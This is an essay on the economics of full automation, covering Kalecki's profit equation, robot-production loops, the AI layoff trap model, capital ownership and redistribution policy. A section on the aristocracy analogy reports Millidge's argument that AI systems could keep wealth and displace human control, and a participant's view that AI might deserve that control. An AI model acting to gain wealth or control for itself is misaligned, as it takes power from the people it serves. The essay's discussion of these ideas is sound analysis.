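Kalecki imagines an economy whose capital grows by 4 percent a year while another 3 percent wears out, so owners invest 7 percent of their capital each year. They can keep doing this as long as they expect sales to keep growing. If they then decide to invest only 6 percent, orders for machines drop by a seventh. The machine-makers lay off workers, who buy less bread, and soon the whole economy's income is about a seventh lower relative to its capital. With so much equipment idle, owners no longer want to invest even 6 percent. Nothing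 in the system returns it to its old rate of growth. New inventions can revive investment, because a firm with the latest machines expects an advantage over firms with older ones, but these inventions may not bring enough investment to keep all the equipment busy.

Sweezy tried to show that consumption must fall behind the output of consumer goods. He argued that capitalists invest a growing proportion of their profits, so the stock of machines grows faster than people's spending. He also assumed that the output of consumer goods grows in step with the stock of machines, in which case shops would fill with goods that people cannot afford. He cited a statistical study from 1936 to support this assumption. But Tugan-Baranovsky had argued that it could fail, because the additional machines might be used to make more machines instead of consumer goods.

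### Where profits come from

Kalecki had already worked out in the 1930s how profits depend on spending. In the simplest version there is no government or foreign trade, and workers spend everything they earn. The country's output then consists of investment goods, what owners consume and what workers consume. The income from selling it consists of profits and wages. Since workers' consumption equals wages, it can be removed from both sides:

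profits = investment + owners' consumption

Kalecki then asked which side causes the other. Owners can decide to invest more or to buy more for themselves, but they cannot decide to earn more. So their spending determines their profits.

Suppose owners invest 30 and spend 10 on themselves, and workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Total income is 100, and profits are 40. If automation cuts wages to 10 and owners invest and spend as before, profits are still 40, while total income falls to 50.

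Firms as a group could lose five sixths of their sales to workers without losing any profit, because profits move from some firms to others. In the table below, every firm pays 60 percent of its sales in wages before automation and 20 percent afterwards.

| | Sales | Wages paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: machines and owners' goods | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Before: workers' goods | 60 | 36 | 24 |
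| After: machines and owners' goods | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| After: workers' goods | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The firms that make machines and yachts earn 16 more, and the firms that make workers' bread and shirts earn 16 less. Owners as a whole have lost nothing, although the economy has shrunk by half. To bring total income back to 100 while wages stay at 10, investment and owners' consumption together would have to rise from 40 to 90.

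Profits could also fall. A bakery chain with idle ovens will not order new ones. If idle capacity cuts investment from 30 to 15, total profits fall from 40 to 25. So owners can make profits without selling to workers, but only if other owners keep spending.

When Kalecki adds government, foreign trade and saving by workers to the equation, profits after tax also rise with a country's export surplus and the government's deficit, and fall with whatever workers save. He used this to correct Luxemburg, who had counted all exports to peasants and colonies as new demand. Only the excess of exports over imports adds to profits, because money spent on imports goes to foreign sellers.

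Government spending can also replace lost consumer demand. If a government borrows to buy weapons, arms makers gain sales and nobody else loses any, but if it taxes workers to pay for them, workers buy that much less and total profits do not rise. Kalecki thought arms orders played a leading part in the American economy of the 1960s, which he found even more absurd than machines that make machines. An army could therefore be a large buyer for owners who fear that automation will leave them without customers, since its orders do not depend on what most people earn.

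Under full automation, wages would be zero and all income would be profit. The basic equation would still hold, so profit would equal what owners invested plus what they consumed.

### Firms that sell only to firms

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes how business could gradually stop involving people. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An investment fund run by software buys the shares. Finally, the company stops making car batteries and supplies trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the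 same thing happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories, and official statistics would show healthy growth.

The simplest case of capital growing without human customers has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and yields 12 tons before it wears out. If the companies put all the steel back into robots, the number of robots grows by 20 percent each round and reaches about 38 times its starting level after twenty rounds. If the owners take the two spare tons per robot for themselves, the number stays the same. Either way, the companies can keep operating without an outside customer as long as they have ore and energy.

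Alexander doubted that such loops would arise except by accident. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a human being. A rich person could pay for a closed loop, but he could not see why anyone would want one. This reasoning is incomplete because a company's customers can change, as they did when the battery company went from supplying car buyers to supplying ore trucks. A loop can also arise without an accident, since it needs only shareholders who keep reinvesting their dividends, as many savers already do.

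Alexander mentions two other ways demand could drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final consumer, and each gets its customer's wishes slightly wrong, the mine may do something that no consumer wants. People might also set up automated organizations with aims of their own. His example is a philanthropist who leaves a fortune to a fund that supports mathematics forever. The fund would be a real customer, and its influence over production would depend on how much money it had.

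Robert Murphy's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) objects that robots cannot multiply without permission if people own the iron ore. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody could stop robots from making more robots. But it protects only the owners of the ore, who could get rich by selling it for robot production.

### AI systems as customers

Rushkoff describes a different way to replace human customers, an idea he attributes to technology billionaires. AI agents would earn digital currency by doing jobs for companies and spend it on the electricity, memory and computing power they need to do them well. Technology firms would then compete for trillions of AI customers and could ignore human ones.

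Counting agents as consumers does not explain who buys what the agents help produce. Suppose an insurance company pays an agent 10 to process claims, and the agent spends all 10 on computing. The computing firm has gained a customer, but the insurer has to recover that 10 from the people or firms it insures. The agent's purchases are part of the cost of insurance, just as petrol is part of the cost of a delivery.

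The answer would change if agents could keep some of what they earned and use it for their own aims. An agent that spent 8 on computing and invested the other 2 would be doing what owners do in Kalecki's equation, and its spending would add to other firms' profits. So it matters whether the law lets AI systems own property. Such ownership was also one of Davidson's two routes from lost wages to a general loss of human control. In his newsletter *Import AI 443* (February 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked what would happen if AI agents had a currency to trade with one another and began paying people to do tasks for them. People would then still earn money, with machines as their employers.

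### Does demand need a purpose?

Kautsky, Luxemburg and Marx all found it absurd that an economy might grow for the sake of growing, but Marx thought capitalists already behaved that way. In a passage that Sweezy quotes, Marx compares the capitalist to a miser who builds factories instead of hoarding gold, and who feels guilty about enjoying the money. Under abstract domination, competition can also push owners to invest even if they want nothing more for themselves, and this pressure does not require a final consumer.

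Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky was at least right that, where firms produce for profit, making coal and steel is as sensible as making bread, provided it pays. He considered this insight Tugan-Baranovsky's lasting contribution.

Owners may also have goals unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to consumption. Alexander could not see why a rich person would pay for a loop of steel and robot production, but a government preparing for war might want one. Others might want to settle space or to be richer than their rivals. This demand would serve human purposes, and it could be very large without providing anything for most people.

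An economy without ordinary consumers would lack a steady source of sales. People have to eat every day, while a firm can put off buying a machine for years. If firms sell only to other expanding firms, each firm's orders depend on whether it expects the others to keep ordering, and a small loss of confidence can spread, as in Kalecki's example. Firms run by software might avoid this if their programs reinvested a fixed share of earnings whatever the outlook. Nobody has tested that, so we can say only that growth without human customers is possible but could be unstable.

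### Who buys what today

American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to the government's first estimate, reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. The economist Dean Baker attributes nearly all the growth in investment to AI. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that spending on business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Home building also fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres crowded it out, while Wiseman attributes the decline to high mortgage rates.

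People are still the main source of demand, though these figures can give the impression that machines have replaced them. Revised figures put GDP growth at 4.3 percent, according to Kommersant's *Imports of equipment for AI reduced US GDP growth in the third quarter* (2026), and growth in consumer spending at 4.2 percent, according to an Economist article quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Spend as if They Aren't Anxious About Costs* (2026). Since consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP, it accounts for about 2.9 of the 4.3 percentage points of growth.

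Much of the AI equipment also came from abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment added about as much to American growth as AI imports subtracted. Kommersant cites an estimate that these imports took 1.5 points off growth. Statisticians subtract imports because they have already counted the same equipment as investment, so the figure does not mean that imports made the economy smaller. The orders were real demand, mostly for foreign manufacturers' goods. Some may have been placed early, since firms were hurrying to beat a tariff due in December.

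The share of consumer spending that comes from the rich is harder to measure. Horwich (2026) compares several sources in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Their estimates of the share spent by the tenth of households with the highest incomes differ widely.

| Source | Share of spending by the top tenth | Trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
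| Moody's Analytics | Over 45% (2025) | Rising steeply | Infers spending from estimates of income and saving |
| Official household survey | 23% (2024) | Fairly stable | Captures under 60% of the spending in the national accounts |
| Experimental official measure | 25.7% (2023) | Almost flat since 2000 | Takes the division between households largely from the survey |

Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimate, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45 percent figure but was confident the share had risen over the past 30 to 35 years. The survey probably errs in the other direction and understates the share. In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, a 2025 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Hoham and Yang note that the top fifth of households receive 47 percent of income in the survey but 60 percent in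 another survey that covers the rich better. Using a method like Moody's but correcting for taxes, they estimate that the top fifth's share of spending rose from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the 2020s, a much smaller change than in Moody's estimate.

Even the highest of these figures does not show how well owners could manage without wage earners, because the top tenth includes many surgeons, lawyers and programmers who live mainly on their pay, and AI could do some of their work. Kalecki's equation is about spending out of profits, which none of these sources measures.

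Hoham and Yang model how households respond to bad news. In their model, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 percent reduces total spending only slightly, partly because unemployed people receive benefits, while a year in which assets earn nothing reduces it sharply. When rich households do more of the spending, the economy becomes a little less sensitive to the job market and a little more sensitive to asset prices.

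In 2026 those asset prices depended partly on AI. Baker thinks that the AI boom was raising share prices, and that these gains were driving consumer spending. If so, AI supports demand through both orders for data centres and shareholders' spending, and both would suffer if investors lost faith in AI. The firms that build data centres expect to earn their money back by selling AI services, mostly to companies and individuals. Many of those companies sell to households in turn, so the boom still looks more like Bukharin's looms, which needed buyers for their cloth, than like coal and iron produced for their own sake.

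## Would firms stop automating to save their own customers?

Firms that still need households to buy what they make have a reason to keep those households in work. In early 2026, many investors doubted that this reason would count for much. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners and so disrupt an economy in which one person's spending is another person's income. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether firms would stop automating before they ruined their own market, and finds that they could foresee the whole problem and still not stop. The cause is a demand externality, meaning that when one firm lays off workers who were also customers, its rivals lose most of the sales.

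### One firm's decision

Suppose seven firms of equal size make the same product. At first, people do all the tasks for a wage of 1 per task. AI can do a task for 0.3, so a firm saves 0.7 on each task it automates. The worker who did the task loses 1 and gets 0.3 back from a new job or benefits, a net loss of 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the product, so the seven firms lose 0.35 in sales. They share the market equally, so the firm that laid off the worker loses 0.05 and its six rivals lose 0.30 between them.

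Firms also have to pay to integrate AI into their work. They start with the easiest tasks, and the cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the first task to 1 for the last. A firm that has automated 35 percent of its tasks would pay 0.35 to integrate the next one. It would gain 0.7 − 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 from automating that task, and its rivals would lose the same amount. Any automation beyond this point costs its rivals more than the firm gains, but the firm keeps automating until it reaches 65 percent, where its own gain falls to zero.

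In symbols, there are N firms, the wage is w, AI costs c per task, and the saving is s = w − c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product, and laid-off workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of demand. The number k sets how steeply the cost of integration rises. If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the average across all firms is ā, its profit per task changes by

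sα − ℓā − kα²/2.

When one firm changes its α, the average changes by only 1/N as much, so the firm does best at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms decided together, they would choose (s − ℓ)/k. Neither share can go below zero or above 100 percent. With the numbers above, s is 0.7, ℓ is 0.35 and k is 1.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income, compared with no AI |
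|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | +0.061 | 76% |
| Two | 52.5% | +0.046 | 63% |
| Seven | 65% | +0.016 | 55% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

Workers and owners both do worse further down the table. When there are very many firms, owners gain nothing from a technology that does a task for less than a third of the wage. Their gain is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen here. If laid-off workers recovered none of their pay, ℓ would be 0.5, and each of the many firms would end up 0.105 per task worse off than without AI.

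### Why foresight does not help

In this model, a firm does best by automating, whatever its rivals do. If they keep their workers, it can cut its own costs while their staff go on buying. If they automate, its sales fall anyway, and it can at least save on wages.

The problem is clearest when integration is free and AI is only moderately cheap. Suppose there are two firms and AI costs 0.7 per task. Automating a task then saves 0.3 but destroys 0.35 of demand. The table shows how one firm's profit per task changes.

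| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates everything |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.175 |
| Firm automates everything | +0.125 | −0.05 |

The bottom row is better for the firm in both columns, and the same is true for its rival, so both automate and both lose 0.05. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to hold back would not solve it, because each firm would still gain by breaking the promise.

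More competition makes the result worse because it spreads the lost sales over more firms. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it takes all of it into account. When there are few firms and AI is only slightly cheaper than people, the need for customers can prevent automation altogether. Suppose a task costs 1 with a worker and 0.9 with AI, so automating it saves 0.1. Each of three firms would lose about 0.117 in sales for every task it automated, so none would automate anything. With a fourth firm, that loss would fall to about 0.088, which is less than the saving, and all four would start automating. If integration also cost nothing, they would automate everything and each lose 0.25 per task. A newcomer that foresaw this might stay out of the market, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the existing firms could then keep both their workers and unusually high profits.

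Firms could try to form a cartel to limit automation. If four of the seven firms in the first example maximised their joint profit, they would automate 50 percent of their tasks. The other three would stay at 65 percent and benefit from the cartel's restraint. Members would also find it hard to check how much the others were automating, and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI cannot easily go back. The Blackburn mill owners' agreement on shorter hours had similar problems.

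In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the writer John Ganz (2026) recognised in the paper Marx's view that competition forces each firm to do things that make sense for that firm but undermine the conditions all firms need. This is a fair reading, although the paper's basic model is milder than Marx's workshop example, because a firm that keeps its workers still gets an equal share of the market and only misses out on a saving.

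The competitive pressure is closer to the kind Marx described when the model is extended so that AI also produces more per task than a person. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then takes some of their sales. Because every firm does this, market shares stay the same, but all the firms automate more than before. Better AI therefore widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be most profitable for them as a group.

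### Ford's five-dollar day

People who think employers will protect their customers often point to Henry Ford. In January 1914 his company announced it would pay five dollars for an eight-hour day, about double the usual rate, and Ford later argued that well-paid workers made good customers.

Historians mostly attribute the raise to the company's trouble keeping workers. The moving assembly line had made the work monotonous, and in 1913 the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000. In *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers report that turnover fell from 370 percent in 1913 to 54 percent in 1914, and they find signs of large productivity gains. Stephen Meyer's *The Five Dollar Day* (1981) emphasizes the company's control over its workers. About half the pay was a "profit share" for workers whose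 habits met the company's standards, which investigators checked by visiting their homes. Henry Ford called the raise one of the company's best cost-cutting moves.

Ford could not have recovered the cost of the raise by selling cars to his workers. The raise was roughly $800 a year for each worker, and even if a worker had spent all of it on Ford cars, the company would have got back only its profit margin on them. Ford needed his workers' effort much more than their purchases, and he paid what Wright and others call an efficiency wage. A firm that could run the assembly line without people would not have had this reason to pay them well.

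### Taxes and transfers

Since firms in the model cannot restrain themselves, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine what a government could do. Applied to the seven firms, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Share the seven firms automate | Share that maximises their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income paid from general revenue | 65% | 35% |
| Tax of 50 percent on profits | 65% | 35% |
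| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Laid-off workers recover 65 percent of their pay, up from 30 | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however much that firm automates. The firm that has automated 35 percent of its tasks can still gain 0.30 from automating the next one, so it continues. Higher sales may also attract new firms, which would shrink each firm's share of the loss further. But a payment that goes only to people who have lost their jobs reduces the demand that each layoff destroys. Retraining does the same if it leads to new jobs. Firms then automate slightly more, but the gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for them jointly shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

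A 50 percent profit tax would cut the firm's gain from 0.30 to 0.15, so it would still gain by automating. Profit-sharing helps a little, since workers spend part of their share on the firms' product. But each firm would receive only a seventh of that spending, so no firm would choose to share its profits for this reason.

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose, which come to 0.30 here. The firm then stops automating at 35 percent because automating another task would no longer be profitable. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they cause to others.

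Firms might oppose the tax even though it corrects a problem that hurts them. It would cost each firm 0.105 per task, averaged over all its tasks, and leave it 0.044 worse off than if AI had never arrived. If the government returned the revenue to firms in equal amounts, they would keep the full gain of 0.061, but laid-off workers would get none of the revenue. If the government gave all the revenue to households, and they spent half of it on the product, firms would gain about 0.009. That is less than the 0.016 they gain without the tax, so they would want at least a little of the revenue.

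The tax would also be hard to collect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that officials could use payroll records, company reports and audits of what firms buy. These sources would work best for a company that replaces its staff. A new company that never had staff has no one to lay off, but it may take customers from firms that then cut jobs. Firms could also move their automated work abroad, which is why the paper discusses international agreements and charges at the border.

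### Where the lost money goes

The model initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate 61 percent of their tasks instead of 65. Each firm would bear more of the demand loss it caused, as if it had three rivals instead of six. The joint optimum would still be 35 percent.

The larger doubt is that owners may spend elsewhere what they save on wages. If they do, Kalecki's equation implies that bakers may lose sales while owners as a whole lose nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a firm with factories and a brand for the mass market cannot quickly start selling luxuries. Their reply is convincing about the bakers, but it does not show that owners as a whole would lose by automating.

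The model also assumes fixed wages. If layoffs push wages down, firms save less by automating. Suppose the wage falls from 1 to 0.6. The seven firms then automate 27 percent of their tasks, while their joint profit would be highest at 9 percent. The lower wage saves many jobs, but total worker income is 49 percent of what it was without AI, compared with 55 percent when the wage stayed at 1. If the wage fell to 0.3, the price of the AI, firms would have no reason to automate and the trap would disappear, but workers would be very poor.

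Firms in the basic model produce as much after automating as before and sell all of it, so their revenue falls only because the price does. Someone who keeps a job can then buy more of the product with the same wage. Laid-off workers are still worse off, since their income falls by 70 percent and the price by less than half. But the paper measures losses in money, and some of what the firms lose goes to their customers as lower prices. Brian Albrecht makes a related point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, arguing against a scenario from the firm Citrini Research in which AI causes an economic crisis by 2028. When the software company ServiceNow loses revenue in that scenario, he notes, its customers' costs fall as well.

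### Could investment replace the lost sales?

Owners save more of their income than workers do, so shifting income from workers to owners increases saving. In a smoothly working economy, interest rates would then fall until other people borrowed the money and spent or invested it. The paper's appendix accepts that in this case the lost demand moves elsewhere and no automation tax is needed to restore it. The loss would be real, it says, if interest rates were already too close to zero to fall much, or if laid-off workers couldn't borrow against their future earnings.

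The second condition is common, since few banks lend against a job someone hopes to get. It makes layoffs hurt workers more than they would if credit were easy to get, but it does not by itself leave firms short of customers, because the owners' savings can still pay for somebody else's purchases. The first condition matters more for whether firms run short of customers, and it did not seem to hold in 2026. Finviz quotes a reply to the Citrini scenario by a commentator named MacDonell, who argues that the American economy was short of supply, not demand, and that the Federal Reserve could still cut interest rates. MacDonell also appeals to Say's law, the principle that production creates income which someone is likely to spend. That spending is not guaranteed, since owners who lose confidence may invest less, as in Kalecki's example.

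The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, worries about investment for a different reason. He thinks data centres have been taking money from other investment, which would support more jobs. He cites an estimate that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, and says it employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

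If Krugman is right, the AI boom can keep up firms' total sales while doing little for the people they lay off. His argument also weakens the case for the layoff trap for now, because data centres can crowd out other projects only if money or materials are scarce, and the trap is most harmful when people save more than firms want to invest. The trap could become a greater concern if the boom ended while firms were still replacing their workers.

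### Are firms in the trap already?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, Brunner (2026) argues that such companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting this. He repeats an executive's remark that AI has provided "air cover" for the cuts.

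The paper's mathematics shows what firms would do if its assumptions held. It does not prove that disaster is coming, although the political scientist and economist Chris Blattman called it "hard proof" of that, according to Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that they may have found a weakness in the economy before it has done much damage. Their proposed test is whether profits fall while layoffs mount, above all in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, such as customer support. In mid-2026, profits per unit of output and hours worked were both rising at American corporations outside finance, but a trap in one industry could still be missed in national averages.

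### When machines can do everything cheaply

The layoff trap exists only while some tasks are still expensive to automate. Suppose integration became easier and k fell from 1 to 0.3. The formula for the joint optimum, (0.7 − 0.35)/0.3, then gives more than 100 percent, so the seven firms would make the most money together by automating every task. Even a monopolist would lay off its whole workforce. For each task, it would save 0.7, lose 0.35 in sales and spend an average of 0.15 on integration, for a gain of 0.20. It would still have customers, because some people would have income from other sources.

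In that situation a tax on automated tasks can no longer raise profits, because firms are not automating more than is good for them as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the remaining problem is who gets the money, and they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Firms as a group would recover only part of that tax as sales, since households would spend some of the money elsewhere. Owners would therefore have little reason to offer such an income themselves, and people without work would have to get it through the state.

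## Could votes, ownership or transfers replace the power to withhold work?

People who could no longer threaten to stop work might have other protection. They could own shares in the machines, or vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners. They might also be safe if the government could not find enough soldiers and officials willing to act against them. Shareholders and pensioners already live without working, but in societies where other people still work.

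### Living off capital

As Davidson pointed out, people would still receive all the income under full automation if they owned all the capital. They could then live on AI's output much as a landlord lives on rent.

But most people own very little capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives figures for how much public company stock different groups of American households own. The right-hand column below shows what each group would receive if all income were distributed in proportion to stock ownership.

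| Households, by wealth | Part of all public shares they own | Income per household, if the average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

Average income would have to rise fiftyfold before households in the bottom half received what the average household gets today. Many of these households own homes instead of shares. Trammell and Patel doubt that cheap houses will gain much value, because such houses are not used to make robots or computers and the very rich will not want them.

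### What happened to the aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that humanity would probably lose its economic dominance even if it started with all the capital and nobody used force. He compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled most governments before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners seemed well placed to own the new industries too, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

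Millidge gives several reasons why industrialists kept much of the gain from industry instead of losing it to landowners. Factories and railways earned more than land, and many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they did not need much of the landowners' money. Landowners could not protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms. They also knew less about industry than the industrialists did. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus, but he could not tell what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AI systems to understand their businesses better than human investors do, and to keep some of the gains for the same reason.

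Even small losses in the original owners' share of all capital add up. If their share falls by 1 percent each time the economy's capital turns over, it drops to half after 69 turnovers. If it falls by 10 percent each time, it drops below half after seven. Faster growth shortens the time between turnovers.

Millidge's argument depends on AI systems being able to keep wealth for themselves. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy wanted to enrich their own families. One reply to Millidge describes an industrial revolution in which most of the industrialists and workers wanted only to make aristocrats richer, which is how AI would behave if it reliably served its owners. Any wealth one human owner lost would then go to another. Millidge recommends preventing AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he thinks firms have little reason to build them when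 obedient systems are more useful.

Another reply is that the aristocrats did not do badly. Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911, yet Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England. Millidge accepts that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He expects most people's living standards to rise even as humanity's share of wealth shrinks.

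England is a favourable example, though. Revolutionary governments in France and Russia seized many nobles' land and killed some of the owners. A nobleman who lost his estate could still take a job in a bank or the army, but a family that lost its capital after full automation would have no work to fall back on.

### Would a peaceful decline be acceptable?

One participant in the debate over Millidge's essay agrees that humanity will probably lose control, but argues that this might not be bad. In this participant's view, sophisticated AI systems could deserve control of the future as much as human children do, and losing control seems terrible mainly to people with a strong loyalty to their own species. The participant adds that many aristocrats gained individually from industry and came to care more about other people's well-being than about the power of their class. A critic responded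 by asking "can I have all your stuff?" and called this position surrendering in advance to whoever takes over.

The joke does not rebut the argument, which depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they have none, wealth that passes to them benefits nobody. If they do, that is still no reason to expect them to treat people well. A person could therefore welcome the rise of AI and still want guarantees for humans.

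### Why full automation could concentrate wealth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as rich people accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who used them became more valuable, which raised wages and limited inequality. Robots can use hammers without workers, so full automation would remove this limit on inequality.

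Suppose one family owns 100 times as much as another. The richer family earns 10 percent a year and saves four fifths of it, while the poorer family earns 8 percent and saves half. After fifty years the poorer family is seven times as rich as it was, but the richer family owns 660 times as much as the poorer one. Today the poorer family's children could catch up by earning high wages or founding a company, but under full automation AI would do the work and found the companies.

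The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares. The highest national figure on record for incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think incomes under full automation might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones, because they have been catching up mainly by putting cheap labour to better use.

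Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that wages can shrink to a negligible share of income in this way only if returns on capital stay high however much of it accumulates. If savers want 5 percent a year and machines wear out at 10 percent, people will stop adding machines unless each new one produces at least 15 percent of its cost every year. Zvi Mowshowitz lists other premises in *Dos Capital*, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can invest sensibly when machines are much cleverer than people, and that private property claims of any size remain secure.

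### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. The tax would discourage saving, which would slow growth more under full automation than it does now. They think it would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves.

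The tax has to be worldwide because investors can build their next factory in another country, and a factory without workers can go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new earnings into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 100 percent a year, that takes about seven months.

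Governments can punish tax havens today because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers. A haven with a fully automated economy could become powerful without a large population, and it might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Governments could tax land, which cannot move, but natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, so a tax on them could not raise more than that. When Patel shared the essay, he wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

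### Giving everyone a share

Governments could also hand out capital directly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey proposals for "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in a public fund or in AI companies, and compare it with a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In their model, once AI can do all essential mental work, physical equipment such as computers and robots becomes the scarce input and eventually earns nearly all income. A tax on AI services would therefore raise a shrinking share of income, while a tax on equipment, or a stake in it, would keep its value.

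An ownership stake grows with the economy automatically, but a basic income rises only if somebody votes to raise it. Suppose average income is 100 and everyone receives a basic income of 10. If average income grows by 10 percent a year for twenty years and the payment stays at 10, the payment falls from 10 percent of average income to 1.5 percent. A stake that paid each person a tenth of average income would by then pay 67. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits.

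They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or the policy will stop reducing inequality. Russia's privatisation supports this claim. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and after further insider deals a few businessmen owned much of the country's industry.

A public fund avoids that problem but lets politicians decide how much to pay. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half the amount set by state law's formula because oil revenue had collapsed. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature did not have to follow the formula. Since then, Alaskans have usually received less than the formula would have given them, even though they could vote.

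### Why people who do not work receive money now

Public pensions are the best evidence that institutions also serve people they don't need. The average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spends about 8 percent of GDP on them. Governments also support children and people too disabled to work. Whether governments would continue this support under full automation depends on why they provide it.

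Votes are part of the reason that retired people, who have no work to withhold, receive public pensions. In American presidential elections, about three quarters of citizens over 65 vote, compared with about half of those under 25. Between 1970 and 1982, the official poverty rate fell from 25 to 15 percent among Americans over 65 and rose from 15 to 22 percent among children, who cannot vote. The demographer Samuel Preston argued in 1984 that older people's political influence helped to explain the difference. But votes cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany created its public pension in 1889, when the emperor still chose the government. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped the pension would draw workers away from socialism. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin found in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) that democracies spent about as much on pensions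 as otherwise similar dictatorships.

Past work also strengthens people's claim to public support. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted that American workers pay into Social Security so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could abolish the programme. Among people too disabled to work, those who used to work get much higher benefits. In 2026 an American who becomes disabled after enough years of contributions receives about $1,630 a month on average. A disabled person without that record can receive at most $994 from the main federal programme for the poor, and usually has to keep savings below $2,000.

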